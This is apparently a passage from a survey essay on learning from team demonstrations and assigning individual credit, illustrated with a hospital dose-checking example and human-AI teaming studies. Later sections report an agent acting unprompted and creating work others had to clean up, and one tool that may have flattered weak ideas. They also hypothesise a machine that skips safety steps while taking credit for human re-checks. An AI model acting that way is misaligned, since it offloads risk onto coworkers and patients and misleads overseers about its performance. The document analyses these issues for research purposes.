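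The *StarCraft* experiment had much sparser data. It used recordings of 100 random teams of three to six, drawn from 200 software agents at different stages of training, so each agent appeared only 1.5 to 3 times on average. Copies of the best third of the agents scored 17.4, 20.3 and 10.0 in three kinds of battle. Outcome filtering scored 15.4, 16.6 and 9.1, and plain cloning scored 12.1, 13.1 and 8.6.

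By far the biggest gains came in a simulation of the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone draws on a shared resource that can run out. The researchers scored groups in three ways and imitated only the top tenth of agents, which means about one agent out of 12 in the smaller experiment:

| Score | Agents and group size | Outcome filtering | Exchange Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource left at the end | 12 agents, groups of 3 | 5,324 | 10,577 |
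| Resource left at the end | 120 agents, groups of 10 | 3,401 | 8,123 |
| Total consumed | 12 agents, groups of 3 | 100 | 343 |
| Total consumed | 120 agents, groups of 10 | 77 | 270 |
| Least consumed by any member | 12 agents, groups of 3 | 4.6 | 44.2 |
| Least consumed by any member | 120 agents, groups of 10 | 3.5 | 33.1 |

Group size probably explains part of this. If a quarter of a population behaves badly, more than half of random pairs contain no badly behaved people, but only about 6% of random groups of ten contain none. In large groups, even the best games include people who should not be imitated. The simulation also suits the method unusually well, because its agents follow fixed rules and so behave the same way in every group.

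### People who adjust to their partners

Real people may not be so consistent, and Franzmeyer and colleagues list this as a problem for future work. Experiments by Barnes and colleagues gave some evidence that people do less when they expect help. If preparers do the same, someone using the Exchange Value can choose the wrong checker.

Suppose every preparer labels doses when the hurried checker is on duty but not when the reliable checker is, because they trust her to catch any mistakes. The hurried checker's doses are then correct 95% of the time and the reliable checker's 90%. Random pairing doesn't help, because the preparers change their behaviour once they know their partner. The hurried checker gets an Exchange Value of +0.05 and the reliable one −0.05, so the learner copies the hurried checker. Paired with a preparer who never labels, that copy would get 50% of doses right, while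 a copy of the reliable checker would get 90%.

People can also change what they do without changing the score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an experiment where people played Overcooked with an AI partner. Over time, the people delivered a growing share of the soups and seemed less inclined to put onions in the pot, but the pairs' overall performance stayed the same. Exchange Values calculated from the early and late games would not have shown this change, although a clone trained on the late games would have learned a different role from one trained on the early games.

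Even when people behave consistently, an Exchange Value is a score for a person rather than an action, so the learner also copies the chosen person's mistakes and ignores what the others did well.

The experiments also couldn't have shown whether a copy had learned when to help. Franzmeyer and colleagues put the same learned policy in every seat, so each copy worked only with copies of itself. The hospital equivalent would pair the copy of a careful preparer with the copy of a checker. Every dose would have a label, and 95% would be correct whether or not the checker's copy had learned to re-check unlabelled doses. A test that pairs one copy with a partner who sometimes lapses would show more, by counting how often the copy helps when help is needed and when it isn't.

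Franzmeyer and colleagues also warn that someone could misuse these values to judge the people in the data. A hospital, for example, shouldn't use them for staff appraisals, because the checker has a negative score despite being reliable.

### Grading whole games or single acts

Grading demonstrators is much easier when they work alone. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates the skill of several demonstrators who each control a simulated four-legged robot. For four demonstrators with true skill levels of 0.100, 0.367, 0.633 and 0.900, it estimated 0.100, 0.366, 0.633 and 0.899. Team records don't allow estimates nearly this precise, and later researchers have dealt with mixed-quality teams in other ways.

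*MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) grades whole games. A language model compares pairs of games, a second program refines these comparisons into a ranking, and the top games become the expert examples. The learner then clones everyone's actions, giving some moments more weight than others but giving all teammates the same weight at any one moment. In the hospital, a skipped label and the re-check that made up for it would count equally.

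In all 19 *StarCraft* battles that Bui and colleagues report, this method beat a version that calculated weights separately for each agent. This is limited evidence against individual credit, because the experiment doesn't show what happens when a good player has bad teammates. The data consisted of 200 expert games and 1,000 poor ones, with one quality grade for the whole team.

*Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a compromise for teams of drones. The method stores flights in which the whole team succeeded separately from those in which only some drones did, and gives the partial successes less weight. This is possible because each drone can succeed or fail individually, unlike a checker, who has no result separate from the dose.

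*Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) presents an older method designed for teams of unequal skill, such as a more skilled and a less skilled worker who each steer a robot arm to lift a large object together. The method trains a network to split the team's reward at each step into a weighted sum of individual rewards. It then trains every agent mainly on the best individual records from agents of the same type.

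In one *StarCraft* battle, this method scored 11.1, compared with 5.2 for the best other method and 2.9 for the recorded teams. It outperformed every other method on all six maps, with both low- and medium-quality data. But it needs a reward at every step, which a hospital can't provide if it learns only whether the dose was correct.

Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, select single acts. They put the robots in a team in a fixed order and train a network to predict the result after it learns each robot's action in turn. A robot's credit is the change in the prediction when its action is added:

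$$A_m = Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_m) - Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1})$$

The robots were retrained on only the highest-credit acts, about 5% of the recorded data, plus some human demonstrations. This raised their success rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points on eight simulated tasks and by 34 points on three tasks with two real robot arms.

Some of the gain came from the human demonstrations, which covered starting positions from which the robots had always failed. On four of the harder simulated tasks, retraining raised the average success rate from 42.8% to 56.0% with these demonstrations and to 50.3% without them. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their method with one that keeps or discards whole team attempts, so it's unclear how much assigning credit to individuals contributed.

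The fixed order also affects who gets credit. If we fit this method to the original hospital records, the average result is 0.925. With the preparer first, a label raises the prediction to 0.95, so the preparer gets 0.025 for it. The checker then gets nothing for either kind of check, because once we know whether there's a label, we know what she will do. If the checker comes first, she gets 0.025 for a quick check and −0.025 for a full re-check, and the preparer gets nothing.

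Xu and colleagues call their order arbitrary. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, would remove the arbitrariness, but the re-check would still be credited with −0.0125. The records contain no quick checks of unlabelled doses, so no way of dividing up these predictions can show what the re-check prevented.

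## Inferring each member's intentions

Results can't distinguish between two checkers who do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose one does a full re-check because the label is missing, and another fully re-checks every dose out of habit. Both do a full re-check on unlabelled doses, and 90% of those doses are correct. They differ only on labelled doses, where the first does a quick check and the second still does a full one.

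A checker who re-checks unlabelled doses may be re-checking every dose out of habit, or only those with missing labels. If we think both explanations equally likely, and that she would depart from either rule 5% of the time, watching her re-check a hundred unlabelled doses leaves the odds even, because both rules predict it. Seeing her give a single labelled dose only a quick check makes it 95% likely that she was responding to missing labels. The score would wrongly favour the habitual checker, because it ignores the time she spends and she gets 97% of labelled doses right, compared with 95% for the other checker. On a ward where everyone labels doses, a copy of the habitual checker would re-check nearly all of them, while a copy of the other would re-check almost none.

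Behaviour cloning would also learn this difference if the record showed the labels and included some labelled doses. A model of intentions adds more when someone acts differently in situations that look identical in the record. Suppose a checker is alert half the time and on autopilot the other half, and she re-checks 95% of unlabelled doses when alert and 5% when on autopilot. A clone would re-check unlabelled doses at random and get 70% of them right. A model that included her hidden state would do no better if it copied both states, but a designer could keep the copy always alert and get 88% right.

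### Mental states that change during a task

*Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) presents a model of this kind, the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL). Each member $i$ has a hidden mental state $x_i$, and the member's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s, x_i)$ depends on both $x_i$ and the visible situation $s$. The probabilities of moving from one mental state to another at each step can depend on what any member has just done, so the model could represent a checker who becomes alert after finding one missing label.

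The learner gets records of situations and actions, with the mental states labeled in only some of them. It starts with rough guesses of the policies and uses them to estimate the mental state at every unlabeled moment. It then recalculates the policies from those estimates and repeats both steps until the results converge.

Each estimate uses what the person did before and afterwards. Suppose our checker handles three unlabelled doses in a row and does a re-check, a quick check and another re-check, and that she stays in the same state from one dose to the next 90% of the time. Based on the quick check alone, there is a 5% chance that she was alert for the second dose. Including the earlier re-check raises the chance to 24%, and including the later one as well raises it to 67%, so the quick check was probably a slip by an alert checker. When the learner updates its policies, it counts that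 dose as 0.67 of a quick check by an alert checker and 0.33 of one by a checker on autopilot.

Seo and Unhelkar tested BTIL on two simulated tasks for a pair called Alice and Rob. In Movers, they carry boxes to a flag, and each box takes both of them to lift. In Cleanup, they carry bags that one person can lift, so they should choose different ones. The hidden state is the place each member is heading for next. In 49% of the training records for Movers, the partners at some point aimed for different places when they needed to agree.

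With 20 marked records of Movers, BTIL's policies differed from the true ones by 0.07 on a scale where zero is a perfect match. Behaviour cloning scored 0.15, no better than assuming random actions (0.14). Adding 180 unmarked records reduced BTIL's difference to 0.05, or 0.04 when it also had to learn how targets change. In that harder version, it got the members' targets wrong about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for a baseline that assumed random actions.

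Seo and Unhelkar also recruited 33 people to play both games with an AI partner. The players selected their destination on the screen as they went, which gave the researchers a record of their intentions. After training on fully marked records, BTIL was wrong about the destination 14% of the time in Movers and 30% in Cleanup. With only a fifth of the records marked, the errors rose to 20% and 42%, compared with 72% and 77% for random guessing.

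This is evidence from real people, though each team had only one human member. It also concerns *what* people intended to do next, which is easier to establish than *why*. If Alice selects the top-left box, we don't know whether she preferred it or chose it because Rob was already on his way to the one she wanted. Similarly, if a checker selected "full re-check" on a screen, we wouldn't know her reason. A hospital could also ask for it, but having to give a reason for every dose might change how she works.

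### Splitting a job into subtasks

BTIL works with tables of situations, so it can't handle large or continuous tasks. In 2025 the same researchers published a successor, the Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*. It gives each member two neural-network policies. The upper one chooses a subtask based on what the member can see and the current subtask, and the lower one chooses actions to carry it out.

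DTIL also alternates between estimating the hidden subtasks and improving the policies, but it handles each member separately. With five possible subtasks per person, this reduces the number of combinations to consider at each step from 625 to 50 for two people, and from almost ten million to 125 for five. The drawback is that each member's model uses only that member's own observations.

DTIL trains by distribution matching. It lets the copies practise the task and adjusts them until each combination of observation, subtask and action comes up as often as in the demonstrations. Training therefore corrects a copy that drifts into unfamiliar situations, whereas behaviour cloning compares actions only in the recorded situations. However, the designer needs an environment where the copies can practise.

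The demonstrators were all software agents. In the two Jobs tasks, a pair divides work between two or three conveyor-belt locations, and in Flood and Movers each member sees only part of the scene. The third column of scores comes from a method that uses the same underlying learning rule for each member but has no subtasks:

| Task (higher is better) | Demonstrators | Behaviour cloning | No subtasks | DTIL | DTIL, 20% of subtasks marked |
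|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, two locations | 24.1 | 9.6 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| Jobs, three locations | 28.7 | 11.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| Movers | −99 | −150 | −107 | −108 | −99 |
| Flood | 4.6 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

DTIL did far better than cloning, but most of that improvement doesn't seem to come from modelling intentions, since the method without subtasks did about as well on three of the four tasks. In two *StarCraft* battles, DTIL and the method without subtasks both won 47% of games, while cloning won 17% and 7%. The demonstrators in these battles didn't follow subtasks, so the results can't show whether DTIL recovers real subtasks.

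Inferring members' intentions accurately did not guarantee good performance. In Movers, BTIL identified the members' subtasks correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for DTIL. But BTIL scored −150 on the task itself, the same as cloning, because it had learned nothing about situations missing from the records.

DTIL's subtasks also need labels to be interpretable, because several different sets of subtasks can explain the same demonstrations. Without labels, a model of the hospital might divide the checker's work into "alert" and "autopilot", or into "before lunch" and "after lunch" if her behaviour happened to change then.

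To see what DTIL had learned, the researchers fixed an agent's subtask and plotted its path, which closely resembled the demonstrator's. Fixing the subtask is the same operation as keeping the checker's copy alert. However, the researchers blanked out the agent's observations of its teammates, so the plots don't show how it would respond to a teammate's mistake.

### Working back from behaviour to goals

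A goal is what someone wants to achieve through a subtask, the next piece of work. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals by looking for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. Knowing someone's goal can be more useful in an unfamiliar situation than knowing their habits. If a machine had inferred that the checker wanted correct doses, and had a model of how doses go wrong, it could work out that it should re-check an unlabelled dose without ever having seen her do it.

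Teams complicate this because the best choice for one member depends on what the others do. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, deal with the problem by averaging. Their method, MAMQL, estimates how good each action is for member $i$ across everything the teammates might do at the same moment:

$$\bar Q_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

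It assumes that people usually choose better actions but sometimes don't, with probabilities

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \bar Q_i(s, a_i)\big)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. MAMQL adjusts its estimates of $\bar Q_i$ until these probabilities fit the demonstrations, and then looks for rewards that would produce those values.

The hospital's preparer labels half the doses, so under this formula labelling and skipping must be worth the same to him. With the recorded checker, labelling raises the chance of a correct dose from 0.90 to 0.95. If he cares about correct doses, the effort he saves by skipping must be worth 0.05 to him. But if he is new and thinks the checker only does quick checks, he believes skipping lowers the chance from 0.95 to 0.50, so the saved effort must be worth 0.45. The same record therefore fits both a slightly lazy preparer who trusts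 the checker and a reckless one who expects no help. MAMQL would choose the first explanation, because it assumes that members respond to how their teammates really behave.

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents each collect gems of their own colour. A purple gem is worth six times as much, but an agent can collect one only when both agents are standing on purple gems. Overcooked is the soup game that Franzmeyer and colleagues used, and the third task is a road junction with four cars.

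| Average reward | Gems (each agent) | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behaviour cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Best other method | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

In Gems, MAMQL's agents went for purple gems and picked up their own on the way, as one would expect of agents with both shared and private goals. The best other method went only for purple gems. In Overcooked, MAMQL earned only slightly more than half of what the demonstrators did. All the demonstrators were programs, and Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases that the formula for $\pi_i$ can't capture.

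### Why so many goals fit

MAMQL can't recover a complete reward function from behaviour alone because it learns only what each action is worth to a member on average over the teammates' actions. Suppose the checker has to choose a type of check before she sees the dose, half the doses have labels, and the average reward for a full re-check is 1. She may value the re-check at 1 with or without a label, which would suggest she likes re-checking, or at 2 without a label and 0 with one, which would suggest she wants to cover for lapses. MAMQL needs an extra rule to choose between these explanations. If she can see the label before she chooses, the method learns separate averages for labelled and unlabelled doses, which removes this ambiguity.

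Even one person's behaviour usually fits several reward functions, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. For example, if the checker received a bonus for picking up a syringe and lost the bonus when she put the syringe down, she would still make the same choices. The same paper warns that an inaccurate model of how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want.

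Teams add another source of ambiguity. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) gives an example with two hunters. Each chooses to hunt stag or hare, and we see both hunt stag. If neither could do better by switching alone, we know each likes this outcome at least as much as hunting hare while the other hunts stag. But we learn nothing about what they would get if both hunted hare. Likewise, watching a hospital pair who always label and quick-check doesn't show us what the checker would want if a label were missing.

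How often someone makes a mistake indicates how bad they think it is. With symmetrical rewards and a known rate of error, Freihaut and Ramponi could work out the differences between some of the hunters' rewards, though not the rewards themselves. So if a checker occasionally doesn't re-check an unlabelled dose, we get some idea of how strongly she prefers to re-check them, whereas if she always does, we learn only that she prefers to.

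Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, accept the ambiguity and look for rewards compatible with the behaviour, without claiming to find the true ones. Their method separates a member's preferences from that member's beliefs about the others. An analyst could in principle use it to compare the trusting preparer with the reckless one, but the method sets each member's beliefs to match what the teammates really did, so it would make the same choice as MAMQL. From records of animals foraging together, it inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, but nobody knows the animals' true rewards, so this doesn't test whether the inferred rewards are correct.

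Before inferring goals, an analyst could check whether the team appears to coordinate well. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives a test for whether recorded behaviour could be efficient, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. If the records pass, the method reconstructs goals that would explain them. The hospital pair would not be efficient if both cared only about correct doses, but they might be if the preparer also wanted to save effort. A pass could therefore simply mean that the analyst had allowed for a preference for less effort.

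### A shared goal or a wish to help

Suppose one checker wants patients to get correct doses. Another is indifferent to the doses but likes the preparer, who cares a great deal about getting them right. Both will re-check an unlabelled dose, and we cannot distinguish their motives using any record of their work with this preparer.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such cases with a simple formula. In a team of two, a person's total reward is

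$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i r_k$$

where $r_i$ is the person's own reward, $r_k$ is the teammate's and $\lambda_i$ is how much the person cares about the teammate. If a correct dose is worth 1 to the preparer, the first checker has $r_i = 1$ and $\lambda_i = 0$, and the second has $r_i = 0$ and $\lambda_i = 1$. Both totals are 1.

Pairing the two checkers with a different preparer distinguishes them. If the new preparer only wants to go home, a correct dose is still worth 1 to the first checker but nothing to the second, who stops re-checking. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing everyone in two groups is enough to recover each person's $\lambda_i$ exactly and their own rewards up to a constant, if teammates behave differently enough in the two groups.

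Observing someone with new partners reveals less about their intentions when everybody wants the same thing. Then $R_i = (1 + \lambda_i)\, r$, so caring about a teammate only makes the common goal more important to that person. People make fewer mistakes when they have more at stake or are more careful, so an analyst who didn't already know how careful the checker was couldn't tell which explained her accuracy. Many good teams are probably close to this case, though the checker's motives may not matter much if she will only ever work with people who share her goal.

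In simulated games with three players at a time, Villin and Dimitrakakis's main method estimated $\lambda$ with an error of 0.024 when the data came from four different groups, and 0.352 when the same amount of data came from one group. Random guessing has an error of 1 on this scale.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with three chefs who work in pairs and are mildly hostile to each other. From these records they built AI partners that were supposed to care about a chef to any chosen degree. Partners built from all three pairs' records behaved almost exactly as intended. When MAMQL learned from a single pair, making its AI partner care more about the chef didn't make the chef better off and sometimes made things worse, since a partner that misreads what a chef wants can get in the way by trying to help. Having only one pair to learn from was part of the problem, because Villin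 and Dimitrakakis's own method also did much worse with one pair.

The proof assumes that people know what their teammates want and care equally about everyone they work with. Real checkers may not meet these assumptions. For example, a checker might gladly cover for a preparer called away to an emergency but not for one who can't be bothered, so no single $\lambda$ would describe that checker.

### Using demonstrations to share out a reward

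Liu, Jing and colleagues (2023), in *Expert demonstrations guide reward decomposition for multi-agent cooperation*, connected imitation and credit more directly. Their agents learn by trial and error from a team reward $R$, and each gets a share according to how closely its behaviour resembles an expert's:

$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\, R$$

The weight $w_i$ comes from a neural network trained to distinguish the agents' behaviour from the demonstrations. The method had the highest win rate, or tied for it, on 20 of 23 *StarCraft* maps. On one of the hardest maps, it won every test game, while the best alternative won 59.6%. That alternative didn't use demonstrations, but another that did won only 8.1%, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the result.

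The demonstrations came from agents that had already mastered the game, with the poor performances removed. A learner with the hospital records, however, doesn't know which parts of the demonstrations are good. Resemblance to the experts is also a poor guide to which member made up for the other's mistake. Suppose an expert preparer skips 5% of labels, a learning preparer skips 50%, and both checkers re-check every unlabelled dose. Skipped labels are ten times as common with the learning preparer as with the expert, but so are re-checks, because every skipped label leads to one. If the weights reflect those frequencies, the preparer who skipped the label and the checker who made up for it get equal shares.

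In more recent work, Zhang and colleagues trained robots with the help of *R2BC* clones. They used demonstrations only to make the task learnable, so an action didn't have to resemble an expert's to earn credit.

### How close the tests came to covering

| Work | Demonstrators | What the tests examined |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and Unhelkar (BTIL) | Simulated pairs, and people with an AI partner | Partners with mismatched targets |
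| *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (DTIL) | Software agents | Different ways of dividing the work |
| Haynam and colleagues (MAMQL) | Software agents | Mixtures of shared and private goals |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | Software agents | How much members care about each other |
| Liu and colleagues | Trained agents or a planning program | Learning from a shared reward |

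None of these tests measured whether a method could recognise compensation. The Movers test with mismatched targets comes closest. If Alice gives up her box and joins Rob at his, she is adjusting to him, but he hasn't broken any rule by preferring a different box. The hostile chefs can block each other's way to the pot, which requires some adjustment, but Villin and Dimitrakakis measured how well their method recovered motives, not whether it could identify the acts that compensated for the obstruction.

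Cleanup could provide a direct test with few changes. Researchers could program Rob to abandon some bags at random, and ask Alice to mark whether she went to each bag because he had abandoned it or because it was next on her route. They could train a model on part of that record, then stop Rob from abandoning bags and see whether the model correctly predicted which trips Alice would no longer make.

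## What wrong credit does to a working team

A method that can't recognise compensation may also change the team it learns from, once it gives people feedback or works beside them. There is a documented case of feedback doing this, but the evidence about working beside people is more scattered.

### A tutor that discouraged help

The computer tutor that counted backing-up as an error trained teams of three on a simulated surveillance task. *Analysis of Communication, Team Situational Awareness, and Feedback* describes a test with 111 people in 37 teams. In each team, two spotters watched neighbouring zones, and a "targeter" judged how dangerous each passer-by was. The members sat in separate rooms, talked over an audio channel, and pressed keys to show the tutor what they were doing.

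The team had to follow a fixed sequence of steps for every passer-by. The first spotter announced that someone was about to cross into the second spotter's zone. The second spotter acknowledged this and alerted the targeter, who acknowledged the alert and assessed the threat. The tutor graded each step by how promptly the right person pressed the right key, and counted both wrong and missing actions as errors. After several errors of the same type, it sent a message such as "It is important to identify targets as quickly as possible".

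Rules like these don't allow for one team member doing another's step. Suppose the first spotter is swamped and misses someone, and the second spotter notices and reports the crossing instead. The rules give the first spotter a missing action and the second a wrong one, so a lapse that the team handled well counts as two errors. In some teams everyone saw every message, but the messages didn't identify whose performance had triggered them. A spotter who had just covered for a colleague couldn't have known whether the tutor was flagging the colleague's lapse or the report that made up for it.

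Nobody knows whether the messages made people help less. Every team received feedback, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers measured prompt acknowledgements and quiz scores, not acts of help. Some participants admitted ignoring the messages, which arrived about every 30 seconds. But feedback from an earlier two-person version of the tutor reduced one type of error, so people do sometimes act on such messages.

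The researchers suggest counting an error only when both of two linked actions are missing. In the hospital, a dose would count as an error only if it had neither a label nor a full re-check. The checker would no longer lose marks for helping, but a missing label would no longer count against the preparer by itself. A preparer who never labelled a dose would have a perfect record when working with the reliable checker and an error on every dose when working with the hurried one. To be fair to both people, the tutor would have to record the missing label as the preparer's lapse and, separately, the re-check as the checker's help.

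They also suggest using body signals, such as skin conductance, to detect when someone needs help. These signals might identify an overloaded preparer, but probably not an unmotivated one.

### How a machine could get credit for other people's help

Now suppose the hospital gives the preparer's job to a machine that learned from human records and continues to learn on the ward. Wrong credit could then build up in a loop:

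1. The machine leaves the label off some doses.
2. The checker notices and does a full re-check.
3. Most of those doses are still correct.
4. The new records show the machine's choices followed by good results.
5. The hospital retrains the machine on those records, or gives it more work because of them, and the machine leaves off more labels.

None of the studies discussed below followed a machine through all five steps, so the loop as a whole is an inference. Some evidence supports the second step, and the third follows from the numbers in the hospital example. The fifth depends on what the training rewards.

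If only correct doses count, retraining should slowly improve the machine, because labelled doses still succeed slightly more often. The machine gets worse only if something else favours skipping labels, such as a reward for speed. As with the preparer who saves effort by skipping, the time saved would have to be worth more than 0.05 if the machine works with the reliable checker, but more than 0.45 if it works with one who always does a quick check. A small reward for speed could therefore stop the machine labelling in a team with covering, even though the same reward would be harmless in a team without it.

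Deducting for the checker's time would remove this incentive. If a re-check takes as much time as a skipped label saves, the two cancel out, and skipping scores 0.90 while labelling scores 0.95. But the hospital can only deduct for time it records.

The shared result would also be a poor warning. Suppose the checker has time for 60 full re-checks in every 100 doses and does a quick check on the rest:

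| Labelled doses per 100 | Unlabelled doses re-checked | Correct doses expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none needed | 95 |
| 70 | 30 of 30 | 93.5 |
| 40 | 60 of 60 | 92 |
| 20 | 60 of 80 | 83 |
| 0 | 60 of 100 | 74 |

As the machine goes from labelling every dose to labelling 40% of them, the success rate falls by only three points, which could easily pass for bad luck. Below 40%, the checker runs out of time, and each further missing label lowers the success rate nine times as much. The hospital could also discover the problem suddenly, when the checker goes on holiday. If the replacement only does quick checks, a machine that labels half its doses has the 72.5% success rate calculated earlier for the preparer's clone.

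People may come to rely on help because they expect it, but a machine could do so without expecting anything, because its training data contain few cases where its own lapses led to bad results.

### People who clean up after an agent

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here that people cover for a machine at work. It studied Team Agent, an AI agent that joined the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The agent scheduled meetings, filed bug reports and summarised discussions, often without anyone asking. Over five months it gave more than 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, choosing both enthusiasts and critics.

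Several of them described extra work that the agent caused. In one team, the agent mistook differences between successive versions of documents for contradictions and left a string of comments asking for corrections. The next morning, developers stopped their own work to deal with the comments. In another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

Some people also prevented the agent's mistakes. They worried that it would repeat confidential information to the wrong audience, so they moved sensitive conversations about hiring to channels it couldn't read. An analyst looking at the agent's records might conclude that it was discreet about hiring, when people had kept that information from it. This kind of covering is harder to detect than a re-check because the record contains neither a mistake nor a correction.

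An agent can also look productive if nobody checks what its work was for. One interviewee said that the agent turned casual brainstorming into "so many documents that no one has ever opened or read". A score based on documents created would count all of them.

But people don't always cover for a machine as they would for a person. One participant said that colleagues would take the time to explain things to a junior member, but expected the agent to be useful straight away. Others ignored it. If the hospital's checker lost patience in the same way and stopped making up for missing labels, the loop would break at the second step. The hospital would see the machine's failures sooner, but those failures would harm patients.

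Qadri and colleagues studied how people reacted to the agent, not whether it improved their work. Their interviews reveal adjustments that a log would miss but don't measure how much anyone's adjustment contributed to the team's results.

### What a tool adds and what people do with it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, did measure results. It randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, and experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the ideas. The tool was built on GPT-4, a model several generations behind those of late 2026.

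| Condition | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

Adding the tool to a pair raised quality by about 0.15, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Random assignment makes these comparisons fair, but they measure the total effect of having the tool, including everything people did differently because they had it. The main analysis treats each pair as a single unit and doesn't divide credit between its members or between them and the AI.

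Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the tool added 0.37 for people working alone and 0.15 for pairs. They suggest from this that about 40% of its value to a lone worker comes from help that would also benefit a pair, and about 60% from standing in for a colleague. They call this split indicative. A 95% interval for the gain to pairs, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.10 to 0.39, so the share estimated at 40% could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

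The experiment comes closer to separating people's contributions because it divided the task into stages. Participants first wrote five ideas, then chose one and developed it. Those with AI had better ideas on average but were worse at choosing among them. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Random choice would give 20%. The better ideas more than made up for the worse choices, so anyone who looked only at the final proposals would have missed the decline in choosing.

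It isn't clear whose fault that decline was. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised weak ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when they hadn't come up with them alone. A learner copying these people's choices would need to know which explanation is right, because the first is a fault in the tool and the second is a habit of its users.

They also measured how many sentences in each proposal closely matched the AI's text. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of their text from the AI, while others kept none. This figure isn't a reliable measure of the AI's share of the credit, because a participant may have kept every sentence but got them by asking unusually good questions, or kept none but taken the central idea from the AI.

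### How people change around an AI

An AI teammate can also affect a result by changing how the people treat each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed the language people shared, what they paid attention to, how similarly they understood the task and how close they felt. If a team does better or worse after an AI joins, some of the difference may therefore come from conversations the AI had no part in. The experiments show that people adjust, but not how much of a team's score a learner should attribute to that adjustment.

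*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a July 2026 paper by Nia Nixon and colleagues, compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team spent 18 minutes discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue in a text chat (Graffius, 2026, *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*). The AI talked the most, but its messages contained the least new information. Students who worked with the AI responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated.

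These measures separate the AI's messages from the students', so they show that the AI talked a lot and added little. But as Graffius points out, they don't distinguish the effect of the AI from the effect of having one student fewer. Comparing pairs with and without an AI, as in the Procter & Gamble experiment, would avoid this problem. The study also had no strong measure of how good the decisions were, so there was no result to give anyone credit for.

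Short studies like this one may miss changes that take weeks. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams who worked with the same AI teammate in weekly sessions of about ten minutes. In nine teams, the AI challenged ideas when the group agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions that others had overlooked.

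Students spoke more sociably to the supportive version from the first session, but rated it less helpful than the challenging version in every session. Its teams reported worse collaboration than the challenging version's teams at first, but better collaboration by the end. A designer who kept the version students rated more helpful would therefore have discarded the one whose teams ended up reporting better collaboration.

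Nixon and colleagues measured students' language, their opinion of the AI and their opinion of the team separately, which is more than most of these studies do. But no team worked without an AI, and the collaboration score came from only three survey questions, not from results. The researchers also changed both versions of the AI after the first session. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison because both changed at the same time, but the changes may have helped the supportive version more. Improvements to the AI could also explain some of the change that seems to come from people getting used to it.

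The same uncertainty affects broader judgements about human–AI teams. Earlier research found that, on average, such teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. In October 2026, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* announced a reanalysis that found this conclusion too pessimistic. The institute's explanation is that earlier assessments underestimated how much people learn to work with an AI.

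If so, the people produce some of the improvement in a human–AI team, even when the machine is the new member. Comparing a team with its better member working alone doesn't show how much. Leaving the machine unchanged for a while would help, because the machine couldn't then be the source of any improvement. Suppose a machine always labels half its doses, and a new checker learns to re-check all the unlabelled doses instead of half of them. The success rate rises from 82.5% to 92.5%. If the designer had also updated the machine that month, the update might have got credit for all ten points.

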